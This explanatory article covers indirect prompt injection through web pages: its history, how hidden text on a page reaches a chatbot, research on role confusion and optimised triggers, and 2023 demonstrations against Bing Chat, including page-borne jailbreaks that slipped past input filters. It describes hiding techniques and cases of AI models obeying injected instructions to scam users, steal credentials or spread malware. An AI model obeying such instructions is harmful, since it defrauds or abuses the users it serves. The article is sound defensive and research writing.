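# Prompt injection through web pages that a chatbot reads, and whether it defeats filters on offensive language

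## What is prompt injection through a web page?

Prompt injection means putting text into a language model's input so that the model follows that text instead of the instructions it should follow. The text can be in a typed message or in material the model reads for a user, such as an email, a document or a web page. Web pages became a way to inject prompts once chatbots could search for, open and view them. A chatbot or agent that can do this is a browsing assistant, and nearly anyone can write text that it may read. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had admitted that such attacks on AI browsers are probably here to stay.

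Much of the worry is about theft, since a successful injection might get an assistant to send somebody's bank statements to a stranger. A narrower worry is that text on a page could get a chatbot to produce offensive language (slurs, insults, threats and hateful statements, as content policies define them) that its maker has tried to prevent.

### What the model reads

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces another. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that the model uses statistical correlations learned in training to predict which character, word or sequence of words might come next in a given context. Anything in that context can change the prediction, no matter who wrote it.

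A browsing assistant's input comes from at least three authors. The company behind the product writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that users normally do not see, on matters such as tone, tools and forbidden topics. The user writes a message. The assistant's software then fetches a page and adds its contents as plain text, HTML, a screenshot or another format. All of this goes into the context window, the single input that the model reads before it answers.

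OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) says that conversations with early chatbots involved only one user and one AI. It defines prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, inserts malicious instructions into the conversation. In one of its examples, a user asks an AI to find apartments that meet certain criteria. One landlord's listing contains text telling the AI to pick that listing whatever the user prefers, and the AI may then recommend a worse apartment.

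### Where the name comes from

The term "prompt injection" is older than the browsing assistants that the attack now threatens. In 2022 developers were building products on OpenAI's GPT-3 by joining fixed instructions to text from customers. A translation service could consist of one sentence asking for a French translation, followed by the customer's text. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that if the customer's text told GPT-3 to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning to the fixed sentence that the text might contain tricks and that the model must carry on translating.

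A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types as a username into a database command. An attacker types a command of their own instead, and the database runs it, perhaps deleting every account. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how such models then worked.

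Willison (2025) credits the first use of the term "prompt injection" to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022. Preamble had already reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. This is the company's own account of being first, but it includes a copy of the email.

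Offensive output appeared almost at once. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. Users soon got it to repeat nonsense and disclose its instructions. One user asked it for a credible threat against the president, and it replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". According to the disclosed instructions, the bot was supposed to be positive about remote work and to speak as "we", and it did both in the threat. A model can often follow an injected instruction and its original instructions in the same answer.

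### A recipe in rhyme

The tweets to the remote-work bot were direct prompt injections because the person talking to the model wrote the text that made it misbehave. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, users can also do this unintentionally. Indirect prompt injection arrives through content that the model reads but the user did not type. In *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) sorted seventeen variations known by late 2023 into six direct classes and four indirect ones. Most of what they found was direct, and they attributed this to how easy such attacks are to test and demonstrate. Indirect attacks had by then worked against Bing Chat, Microsoft's browsing chatbot. The paper's mildest indirect example is an instruction to reply only in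 emojis, written in white text on a white page.

For example, suppose a user gives a browsing assistant the address of a lentil soup recipe and asks for a short summary. The page has a list of ingredients, a method and comments. It also has an instruction for AI assistants to answer in rhyme, written in white text on a white background between the method and the comments.

A person who opens the page sees a small gap there. The assistant's software downloads the same page and, in this example, converts it to plain text, which removes the colour, so the hidden line now looks like any other. (If the assistant had worked from a screenshot, this trick would probably have failed.) The context window then holds the maker's system prompt, the user's request for a short summary, and the text of the page with the extra line somewhere in the middle.

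The model may write an ordinary summary of the soup recipe, with or without a note that the page contains a line meant for AI assistants. OpenAI describes training its models to ignore injected instructions or flag them to the user. If the model writes a rhyming summary instead, the injection has succeeded, even if the quantities are all correct. The user never saw the line, so they have no obvious way to tell why the summary rhymes and would reasonably put it down to a quirk of the chatbot.

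White letters keep human visitors from noticing the line, but the model would read it in ordinary black type too. Prompt injection can also happen by accident. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts he has kept up since 2022, describes a chatbot built to answer questions from the documentation of one of his software projects. When somebody asked it for the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil with views on snacks. The chatbot searched the documentation for passages related to each question and pasted them into the prompt. The search always returned the closest match, however poor, and in this case that was a release note where Willison had demonstrated a feature by telling a model to pretend to be a gerbil. The chatbot's model followed that instruction, although Willison had written it as an example for human readers.

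### Injection and jailbreak

Nothing in the soup story breaks a content policy. A maker that forbids insults has no rule against couplets, so its protections against offensive language would not be triggered. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training tells it to refuse. An injection is defined by whose instructions the model follows, not by what it produces. A user who types a role-play to coax a slur out of a chatbot is attempting a jailbreak. Willison would not call this an injection, because he uses the term only when an application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

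A single text can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. If the hidden line on the recipe page asked the assistant to insult the reader, it would still be an injected instruction, and it would still work only if the assistant followed it instead of the user's request for a summary. It would also have to get past whatever the maker has set up against insults. If it got past the model's own training, it would be a jailbreak as well.

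How much harder that makes the attack depends on where the maker put the rule. The cheapest place is the system prompt, in a sentence telling the model to stay polite. Willison points out that many chat applications do add safety rules this way, and that prompt injection threatens exactly those rules, since they are text in the context window like everything else. Refusal training goes deeper: it teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Willison's example is Llama 2, a Meta model that strongly resisted harmful prompts even with no system prompt at all. Two further protections sit outside the model. An input filter is a separate classifier that checks text before the model reads it, and an output filter is a separate classifier that checks the answer before or while the user sees it. An injected instruction that wins over the model has not thereby won over a separate classifier.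 (It may still try. In 2022 Marco Buono showed a language model, set up as an injection detector, reporting that all was well because the text under inspection had asked it to.)

Not everyone distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking as Willison does. OWASP treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. According to the trade outlet SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description tied injection closely to jailbreaks, and its 2025 edition separates direct from indirect injection more clearly. According to an OECD summary, the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST lists prompt injection and misuse as separate items. Rossi and colleagues' basic example of prompt injection is a role-play in which the chatbot becomes the user's late grandmother and explains a crime at bedtime. Willison uses nearly the same example to illustrate a jailbreak. A success rate for "prompt injection"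 can therefore describe tests in which users typed role-plays into a chat box and no web page was involved, so it is worth checking what was tested before applying the rate to browsing.

Willison insists on distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking mainly because he thinks the stakes differ. In his view, a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do, and an assistant with access to private email can do a lot of damage. By that measure, a rude summary from a chatbot with no such access is a minor harm, though it matters more to a user who asked an ordinary question and got abuse.

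### Who writes the text, and what they want

Four parties have a hand in what the assistant reads and says.

| Party | What it contributes | What it may want |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The request, and often the choice of page | A useful answer; occasionally an answer that the maker's rules forbid |
| The site owner | The page itself, including parts that visitors cannot see | Visitors, sales, a favourable summary; occasionally a joke at the expense of AI assistants |
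| A stranger who posts a comment or review | A few lines on somebody else's page | To promote or run down a product, to play a prank, to offend |
| The chatbot's maker | The system prompt, the model's training, the filters | Helpful answers and no scandal |

No row is labelled "attacker" because several of the parties listed can play that role. Alt and colleagues define an attacker as anyone who deliberately tries to disrupt a system or to make it do something they have no permission to make it do. On the recipe page, the attacker could be the owner, who controls every word, or a commenter, in which case the owner may never learn that the page hosts an attack. OpenAI also mentions this second possibility, with instructions placed in a comment on a listing or in a review.

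The attacker could also be the user. When a stranger's line makes the assistant insult somebody who only wanted a recipe, the user is the victim, and both the user and the maker would like the model to ignore the page. But a user can also pick or write a page because it contains instructions that the chatbot would refuse if they appeared in the chat box. The page is then another way of delivering a jailbreak. The user may hope that the maker checks fetched pages less strictly than typed messages. OpenAI's definition, in which a third party misleads the model, does not really cover a user who writes the page. Alt and colleagues leave a similar gap, since their "user" is exposed to a risk rather than creating one.

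The technical path is the same whether the user is seeking offensive output or is unsuspecting, but the harm differs. A user who wanted the chatbot to produce a slur mostly gains a screenshot that could embarrass its maker, while an unsuspecting user receives abuse from a product they trusted and may not know that a third person wrote the request for it. A demonstration in which a researcher builds a page and then asks a chatbot to read it does not by itself show which case it represents.

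### Instruction and copying

A web page can cause a chatbot to produce offensive language in two ways. In the first, called prompt injection, the page contains instructions to write something offensive, and the model follows them. The page itself may contain no offensive words. Every case so far has been of this kind.

A chatbot can also produce offensive language by copying it from the page. Suppose the page with the soup recipe no longer contains the hidden line, but one commenter has called another an offensive name. The user asks what people thought of the recipe, and the assistant repeats the name in its answer. This is not prompt injection, because the only instruction came from the user, whose request was innocent. The relevant distinction is between using an offensive word and mentioning it, which means quoting or discussing it.

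## How do instructions on a page reach the model, and why does it obey them?

An instruction on a web page to write an insult reaches the model by the same path as an insult already in the page's text. An injected instruction has no effect if it is lost along the way, but if it reaches the model, it competes with the user's request, and the model has surprisingly little information to tell the two apart.

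### From the server to the context window

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a manual page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes one way a web page reaches a model. Claude decides whether to fetch a page. It requests one when a user asks for a summary of an article and gives its address, but answers a general question directly. The tool accepts only addresses already in the conversation, whether the user typed them or an earlier search or fetch returned them.

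The tool then requests the page from the site's server, which can send an assistant a different page from the one it sends a person. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions, and they warn that their search would miss a site that serves such instructions only to AI agents. A user who opened the page in a browser would not find the instructions, even in the source code. Anthropic's tool also stores pages it has fetched and may return an older version, so an injected instruction can presumably still reach the model for a while after someone deletes it from the page.

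A browser would now render the page by applying its style rules (colours, sizes, positions) and running its JavaScript, the small programs that come with it. Anthropic's tool does not run JavaScript, so it never receives any text that those programs would have loaded. In *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a set of independent tests, one long programming tutorial came back as a title, a notice and the placeholder for a menu. Many sites load their comments with JavaScript, and on such a site a hostile commenter's instructions could not reach the tool, though the site owner's still could.

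A text extractor then removes most of the HTML file's tags, scripts and style rules and keeps the words, usually including hidden ones. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, reports that hidden text got through every extractor he tried, because an extractor does not apply the style rules that hide it.

The result may still be too long. Models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic estimates that an average page of 10 kilobytes comes to about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page to about 25,000. Developers can set a limit, and the tool cuts off whatever exceeds it. In the independent tests, a limit of 5,000 tokens cut off one page in the middle of a web address in its navigation menu, before the tutorial began. An injected instruction is therefore more likely to survive near the top of a page than in the last comment. Khodayari and colleagues found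 about 53 percent of injected instructions in response headers or early parts of the HTML, and they interpret this placement as strategic. These may also just be the easiest places for site operators to add a line to every page.

A newer version of Anthropic's tool lets Claude write a short program that filters the page before it enters the context window, keeping only what seems relevant. Anthropic offers this as a way to save tokens. The program might remove a stray line about rhyming from a soup recipe, but only by luck.

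Finally, the tool inserts the text. In Anthropic's format, the page becomes a document inside a "tool result", a block that includes the page's address, title and retrieval time. This labels the page as outside material but doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it differently.

### What each page representation keeps

A model can receive a web page in forms other than plain text. Khodayari and colleagues also gave models the HTML, the raw response (everything the server sent) and a structured snapshot that software generates from the rendered page. Other assistants look at screenshots.

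| Page representation | What survives | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words of the page, including words that styling hides from people | Colour, size and position; comments in the code; usually the descriptions attached to images |
| HTML | Words, tags, attributes, scripts, comments and metadata | Response headers; the look of the finished page |
| Raw response | Everything in the HTML, plus the response headers | The look of the finished page |
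| Structured snapshot | Words, with cues about which elements are visible, what they are for and which ones a user can click | Most of the code, including comments |
| Screenshot | What a person would see | Nearly everything that rendering hides |

The recipe page's HTML includes the white line and often the style rule that made it white, which gives the model a clue that somebody did not want people to read the line. The clue is missing if the rule is in a separate style file, or if the page is converted to plain text, which keeps the line but not its color.

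Khodayari and colleagues think this explains why their thirteen models complied most often with instructions in plain text, at 3.9 percent against 1.1 percent for HTML. Their explanation fits, but the comparison makes HTML and raw responses look somewhat safer than they are. Both are much longer than plain text and overflowed the context windows of some models, which then failed to produce a usable summary rather than resisting the attack.

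### Text that people do not see

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injected instructions, about 70 percent of them in places that browsers never display. The most common location was HTTP response headers, short technical fields that a server sends ahead of the page, which held 7,887. Of the five representations, only the raw response includes these headers, so an assistant that works from any of the others would never receive those instructions. Another 1,996 were in structured data (facts that sites supply for search engines), 675 in comments in the code, and 221 in metadata such as page titles and descriptions.

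The rest were in ordinary page elements. Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in a browser to check whether a visitor would see the text, and categorized the methods used to hide it. Site owners often combine methods, so one instruction can appear in several rows.

| Method | How it hides the text | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching colours | The letters have the colour of the background, or nearly | 2,397 |
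| Covering | Another element lies on top of the text | 1,860 |
| Outside the window | The text lies beyond the visible part of the page | 1,802 |
| Tiny type | The font size is one pixel or less | 1,358 |
| Tiny elements | The box around the text is at most one pixel wide or high | 851 |
| Display switched off | A style rule tells the browser not to show the text | 281 |
| Clipping | A style rule cuts away the area where the text would appear | 108 |
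| Layering | The text sits behind the page's other layers | 29 |
| Transparency | The text is fully see-through | 20 |
| Off-screen position | A large negative offset pushes the text off the page | 20 |

Some of these counts may be too high. Text counted as matching its background if the contrast ratio was below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for body text, so the count would include pale grey letters that a person can read with some effort. The test for text outside the window compared its position with the visible area, so it might include lines that a visitor could scroll to. Still, *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, also names matching colours as the most common method.

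None of these methods stops a plain-text extractor that ignores style rules. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes the same weakness in PDF files, where an attacker only has to put instructions in a representation that the software reads and the user does not inspect.

Deleting all invisible text would be a crude remedy because some of it is useful. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tested eight ways of hiding instructions in HTML, two of which used image descriptions and labels for assistive technologies such as screen readers. Blind users depend on both. An assistant that discarded them would remove the occasional attack but also lose the only description of a photograph.

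Unicode tag characters also hide text, but without any styling. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a set of "tags" that repeat the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation but that software normally does not display. The capital L is number 4C in hexadecimal, and the matching tag is E004C. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a blog post of October 2024, gives the harmless example of a text file that most browsers show as a pair of empty square brackets, although the brackets contain the words "Language Log" in tag characters.

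Riley Goodside, who had demonstrated the translation trick on GPT-3 in 2022, showed in January 2024 that ChatGPT could follow instructions written in tag characters. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom Language Log quotes, guessed that the models had learned to read these characters from examples in their training data. The characters are useful to an attacker because they are invisible without any special formatting. Somebody who posts a comment on another person's site usually cannot change the text's colour or shrink it to a pixel, but may be able to paste tag characters. The site can strip them, as WordPress apparently does, and so can the assistant's maker. Microsoft had fixed a vulnerability of this kind in its Copilot assistant by August 2024.

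### Text that the model does not see

A custom font can do the reverse and show the user words that the model never reads. The browser displays each character using the drawing that the font supplies for it. If the font pairs characters with the wrong drawings, the screen shows different text from the text in the page's code.

LayerX, a browser security company, built a page on this principle. Its code contained harmless fan fiction about a video game and a short block of apparent gibberish. Style rules shrank the fan fiction to nothing, and the font turned the gibberish into readable instructions that, if followed, would have given an attacker control of the user's computer. In December 2025 LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, whether the page was safe. None raised any concern. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide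 malicious commands* (2026) compares the page to a book with a second message in ink that only humans can see.

LayerX says the trick can compromise every AI system on the market, but its test doesn't show that. According to LayerX, the eleven assistants it tested fetched the page's code without fully rendering it. An assistant that looked at a screenshot would have seen the same words as the user. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of the Dia browser called LayerX's report out of scope, and Perplexity described the problem as a known limitation of language models that read web content. Google first gave the report a high priority, then closed it in January 2026. LayerX says only Microsoft fully addressed the problem.

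LayerX classifies its demonstration as prompt injection, but the model in it doesn't follow anyone's instruction. It accurately describes text that differs from what the user sees. The trick is a poor way to elicit offensive language, since an assistant cannot repeat or obey words it never received. But it could mislead a parent who asks whether a page is suitable for a child.

### Six instructions on a page about bins

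Saxton, who runs a system of several AI agents at home, traced instructions from a web page to an AI assistant's answer. On 15 September 2026 he published a fake council page about bin collections. It listed a subscription at £52 a year, a second bin at £40, and collections on Tuesdays in the north of the district and Thursdays in the south. Saxton added six instructions for any AI assistant that read the page. He put them in a comment in the code, a block with its display switched off, white text on white, the description of an image, a one-pixel element and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. In them he told the assistant to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell him that the subscription was free.

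The extractor dropped two of the six, the comment and the image description, because neither counts as text on the page. The other four came through in the same form as the collection days.

Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could use a command line, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, message or agent.

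The assistants did well, but this is modest evidence. Saxton tested one page on one person's system, and the page was not subtle. It gave four instructions in a row, several of them unrelated to bins, which would put a careful human reader on guard too. A single line asking for a slightly ruder tone might stand out less, and he did not try one. Saxton does not rely on the result. He expects the next page to use different words, and he has a separate program that blocks any agent from writing, sending or running anything once it has read a page.

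### One stream of tokens

The system prompt, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The software separates them with special tokens, such as one that opens the user's turn and another that opens a tool result, but the model has to learn from examples what these tokens mean. Databases can be protected from SQL injection by sending commands and data through separate channels, but a language model has no equivalent.

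The design of a standard model does little to help it tell instructions from data. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. The word "rhyme" starts with the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger hid it on a page. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed amount, so that instructions and data differ from the first step.

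Training then teaches the model to follow instructions. In an ordinary training conversation, the request is in the user's turn and is also worded like a request, so a model that relies on the wording does about as well as one that relies on the marker. The two cues conflict when a web page contains an injected instruction, because the marker identifies the text as a tool result but the wording resembles a user's request.

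Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which cue has the most influence on the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output) and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to recognise the role from these recordings. Since the passages were identical, the probes could learn only how the markers affect the model's internal activity.

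They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they wrapped the users' messages in the markers for tool output, the probes still gave the messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, and never more than a 20 percent probability of being tool output. These models represent text that sounds like a user much as they represent text that comes from one, even when it is labeled as something else.

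Ye and colleagues tested whether this affects what a model does. They asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They varied only the framing of the command, and some framings claimed that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command was least like user text, by the probes' measure, and 70 percent of the time when it was most like it. The framing could also have influenced the agent in some other way, but the link held among commands with the same claimed role.

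A separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. Ye and colleagues typed harmful requests into a chat, along with text that imitated a more trusted role, and got past refusal training in 61 percent of cases. When another model rephrased the added text to change its style but keep its argument, the rate fell to 10 percent. The experiment didn't involve a web page, so these figures do not show what a page can do. They do suggest that refusal training, too, can fail when text merely sounds as if it came from a more trusted role.

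The same probes are also relevant to the simplest protection against offensive language, a politeness rule in the system prompt. The further into the system prompt a token appeared, the less the model represented it as system text, and inserting extra system markers did not change this. A rule at the end of a long system prompt may therefore affect the model less than its author expects.

### Where the model's attention goes

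Other researchers have studied attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) builds on a finding by Hung and colleagues that, during an attack, attention shifts from the user's task towards the injected text. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tracked this shift while an algorithm improved an attack step by step, and found that the better versions drew attention from the user's prompt to the injected instruction.

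A shift of attention toward the injected text might be a symptom of obeying it rather than a cause. *IterInject* (2026) reports an attempt to test this in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. In 28 cases where an injection had succeeded, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the injected text in a band of middle-to-late layers. This reversed about nine of the successes (32 percent), compared with about four (14 percent) for early layers and three (11 percent) for the last ones. The paper says this confirms that the attack takes hold in the middle-to-late layers, which seems a strong conclusion to draw from nine cases, especially as about two thirds of the attacks still worked.

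Attention and role confusion are compatible explanations, since an attention head may well favour an injected sentence because it looks like a user's request. Role confusion is harder to reconcile with a finding that *Heads of Security* (2026) cites from earlier work: a model's internal activity can reveal that its input contains an injected instruction. The model therefore has some information that something is wrong, but that information does not always determine its answer. Ye and colleagues hold that the model fails because it does not register who is speaking. Yet in six of the 5,200 trials run by Khodayari and colleagues, a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German. Six cases cannot refute Ye and colleagues' explanation, but in those six, noticing the instruction did not stop the model from following it.

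Ye and colleagues would also be cautious about Saxton's result. They point out that a model can ignore a command either because it recognises the source or because it has seen similar attacks in training, and they think current models mostly do so for the second reason. Requests to email configuration files are a familiar kind of attack, so Saxton's assistants would have passed his test whether or not they recognised the source.

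### The attack as a formula, and as a search

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, state the attack formally. The attacker looks for a text $x_{adv}$ such that

$$LLM_{\Theta}(\text{Combine}(x_{trusted}, x_{adv})) \approx y_{target}$$

Here $x_{trusted}$ is the trusted instruction, $y_{target}$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\Theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. "Combine" covers everything the software does to put the texts together, including any filtering and markers. On the recipe page, $x_{trusted}$ is the request for a short summary together with the system prompt, $x_{adv}$ is the white line, and $y_{target}$ is a summary in rhyme. If Combine drops the line, as Saxton's extractor dropped the comment, the attack fails because the model never reads the line.

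The formula is the same for a rhyme and an insult, but for an insult $x_{adv}$ has to overcome refusal training as well.

Attackers can write $x_{adv}$ by hand, using ordinary sentences, role-play and similar tricks. They can also let an algorithm search for it. The usual one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which adjusts a short run of tokens, called a trigger, to make the target output $y_1, \dots, y_m$ as probable as possible. In other words it minimises

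$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $x$ is the whole input, trigger included. Trying every possibility is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a trigger of 25, there are $100{,}000^{25}$ combinations, or $10^{125}$. GCG instead uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would alter the result, to pick out promising replacements of a single token. It tests those, keeps the best and starts again.

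A search like this normally needs the model's parameters, which the makers of closed chatbots do not publish. Pandya and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the entire context window, which they admit is often unrealistic. An attacker who leaves a comment under a recipe does not know what the next user will ask, so they need a trigger that works for many different requests.

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) describes a search for such triggers. The team presented the work at the EMNLP conference that November under the title *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Their agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, inside Browser Gym, a framework that lets a model operate a browser. Browser Gym gives the model an accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of the page's elements.

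They chose five real websites and a target action for each. On chess.com the agent was to give up its task with a message about cheating, on a tour company's site to click an advertisement, and on Google Translate to close the tab. On the other two, a number game and the site of Norway's mission to the United Nations, it was to follow a particular link. For each site they optimised one trigger over 25 user requests, inserted it in the part of the prompt that held the page, and tested it on 200 requests. The lowest attack success rate was 83 percent, on the tour company's site. The agent was more likely to do as the user asked when the request was concrete and called for one obvious action, such as clicking a certain logo.

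Triggers that had to work across different sites did worse. Johnson and colleagues optimised one on eight login pages to make the agent reveal the user's username and password, then tested it on eleven others. It extracted both on three of the eleven, and at least one on six.

These rates are high, but the model was easy to attack. It has only eight billion parameters, anyone can download it, and the attackers could practise on the exact model. When Johnson and colleagues tried their single-site triggers on two other open models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the attack failed. They cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues (2023), however, in which triggers optimised on several models at once did transfer to others. That work introduced GCG as a way to jailbreak models into producing objectionable content. Johnson and colleagues used the method only for clicks, closed tabs, refusals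 to play and stolen passwords, so their success rates are not direct evidence about offensive language.

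## What did the first attacks on browsing chatbots show?

The first attacks on browsing chatbots used ordinary English sentences and needed no search algorithm. In 2023 people put such sentences on web pages and got Microsoft's Bing Chat to follow them, and in December 2024 the Guardian newspaper did much the same to ChatGPT's search feature. Microsoft later renamed its chatbot Copilot in Bing, and OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025, as the security writer Schneier notes in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* Because newer systems have replaced the ones tested, the old tests can't show how today's models or filters behave. But one of them does describe what Bing Chat's filters did when a jailbreak came from a web page instead of the user.

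### Mock applications

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They started before Bing Chat existed, so they built mock applications to attack. Their chat app ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 or GPT-4. The app could search, view the page a user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. None of these tools connected to the real internet. When the model requested a page, the software returned text the researchers had prepared.

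In one demonstration, the model followed an injected instruction to check a server for updates before each answer, and the server returned an instruction to talk like a pirate. When the user then asked for a summary of a page about birds, the model wrote it in pirate dialect but kept the facts about tool use and disease. In another demonstration, the model saved the pirate instruction in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it answered normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it talked like a pirate again. The researchers also wrote an email that got the assistant to send copies of it to everyone in the user's address book.

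A short warning against prompt injections in the GPT-4 app's system prompt did not help. But the set-up also made the attack easier. In the published transcripts, the app passed emails and fetched text to the model as system messages, the role that is supposed to have the most authority, instead of as tool results. The researchers also set the sampling temperature to 0, so the model picked the most likely next token each time. This makes a demonstration easier to repeat, but the result is weak evidence of how often the attack would work under ordinary settings.

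### Bing Chat in the sidebar

Bing Chat was a better test because it was a real product with filters. It ran on GPT-4 and could appear in a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the open page if the user allowed it. Kai Greshake said in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* that his team got access only after releasing a first version of the paper. They had a public demonstration by 1 March 2023, and Willison called it a really clever attack in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*.

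Greshake's demonstration page contained instructions in text of font size zero. The attack worked if the user chatted with Bing while the page was open, even if they didn't ask about the page. Greshake told Vice that instructions in a comment on someone else's site would work just as well, and that the injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page.

For the paper's tests, the team put the instructions in HTML comments in files on their own computers, so that no stranger would run into them. The sidebar evidently gave the model a version of the page that kept comments, unlike the extractor in Saxton's test. An attacker who relies on web search also needs the search engine to find the page and pass it to the model. Greshake and colleagues believed this would work, but their tests with local files did not include it.

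They sorted the possible harms into six classes and demonstrated attacks in each.

| Class of harm | What the researchers got the model to do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coax the user into giving their real name, then offer a link that would pass it to the attacker | Mock application and Bing Chat |
| Fraud | Announce that the user had won a gift card and had to log in to claim it | Bing Chat |
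| Malware | Recommend a malicious link as an urgent update, or slip it in among genuine sources | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Forward the attacker's email to all contacts | Mock application |
| Intrusion | Take new orders from a server, or store the injection in long-term notes | Mock application |
| Manipulated content | Summarise wrongly, take a political side, avoid one newspaper, deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
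| Availability | Run pointless background tasks until the chat timed out, or spoil its own searches | Bing Chat |

They also tried to influence GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, and found that the effect shrank a good deal in larger projects.

Offensive language is not one of the six classes. The closest is defamation, which the researchers listed under manipulated content. They considered it plausible but gave no example because the subject was too sensitive. For the political answers, the injected text described a person with conservative or liberal views and told the model to agree with that person, without naming any topic. Bing Chat then took that side on one topic after another. An attacker who wanted a hostile chatbot might likewise only have to describe a character and leave the wording to the model.

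The paper gives no attack success rates. Greshake and colleagues explain that a rate would depend on what users ask first and how well the manipulation holds up over a conversation, and that measuring it would take many repeated runs with different wordings. They left that to future work. They say their attack texts often worked at the first attempt, and they kept their spelling mistakes in to show how little care was needed. Some attacks were less reliable, such as telling Bing Chat not to search, which worked often but not every time. The demonstrations show that a page could do these things to Bing Chat in 2023, but not how likely they were to happen to someone who opened such a page.

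### The same jailbreak, typed and on a page

Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but when the same kind of text came from a web page, the model followed it and the conversation continued. If the model then wrote something that clearly broke the rules, the text disappeared while it was still being written. Greshake and colleagues give the example of an answer about how to make a bomb. The model kept playing the character the page had given it in later turns.

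All of this comes from a footnote that gives neither the number of attempts nor a list of the answers that disappeared. It is still informative because it shows that Bing Chat's protections did not all fail in the same way.

To explain the ended session, Greshake and colleagues inferred that Microsoft filtered the user's input and the model's output but not content from outside. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) is consistent with this. It describes classifiers that flag harmful content in search queries, chat prompts and generated responses, and a flag could lead Bing to withhold an answer or change the subject. It also mentions filters on search results, but a page open in the sidebar is not a search result. If the inference is right, the jailbreak on the page got through because the input filter never checked it, and the same classifier might have caught the text if Microsoft had applied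 it to pages.

The filter might also have missed the injected prompt. Greshake and colleagues wrote one of their attacks in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and Bing Chat decoded it and followed the instructions. A filter that looks for suspicious English would have had trouble detecting that attack. Nobody outside Microsoft could test this explanation, or even be sure that a separate classifier ended the sessions. The model itself may have ended them, responding to a typed jailbreak but not to one on a page.

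GPT-4's refusal training failed at least some of the time, since the model started writing answers it should have refused to write. The footnote doesn't show whether refusal training is weaker against pages than against users, because Bing Chat cut off the typed jailbreaks and left no answers to compare. The model might have given in to those too.

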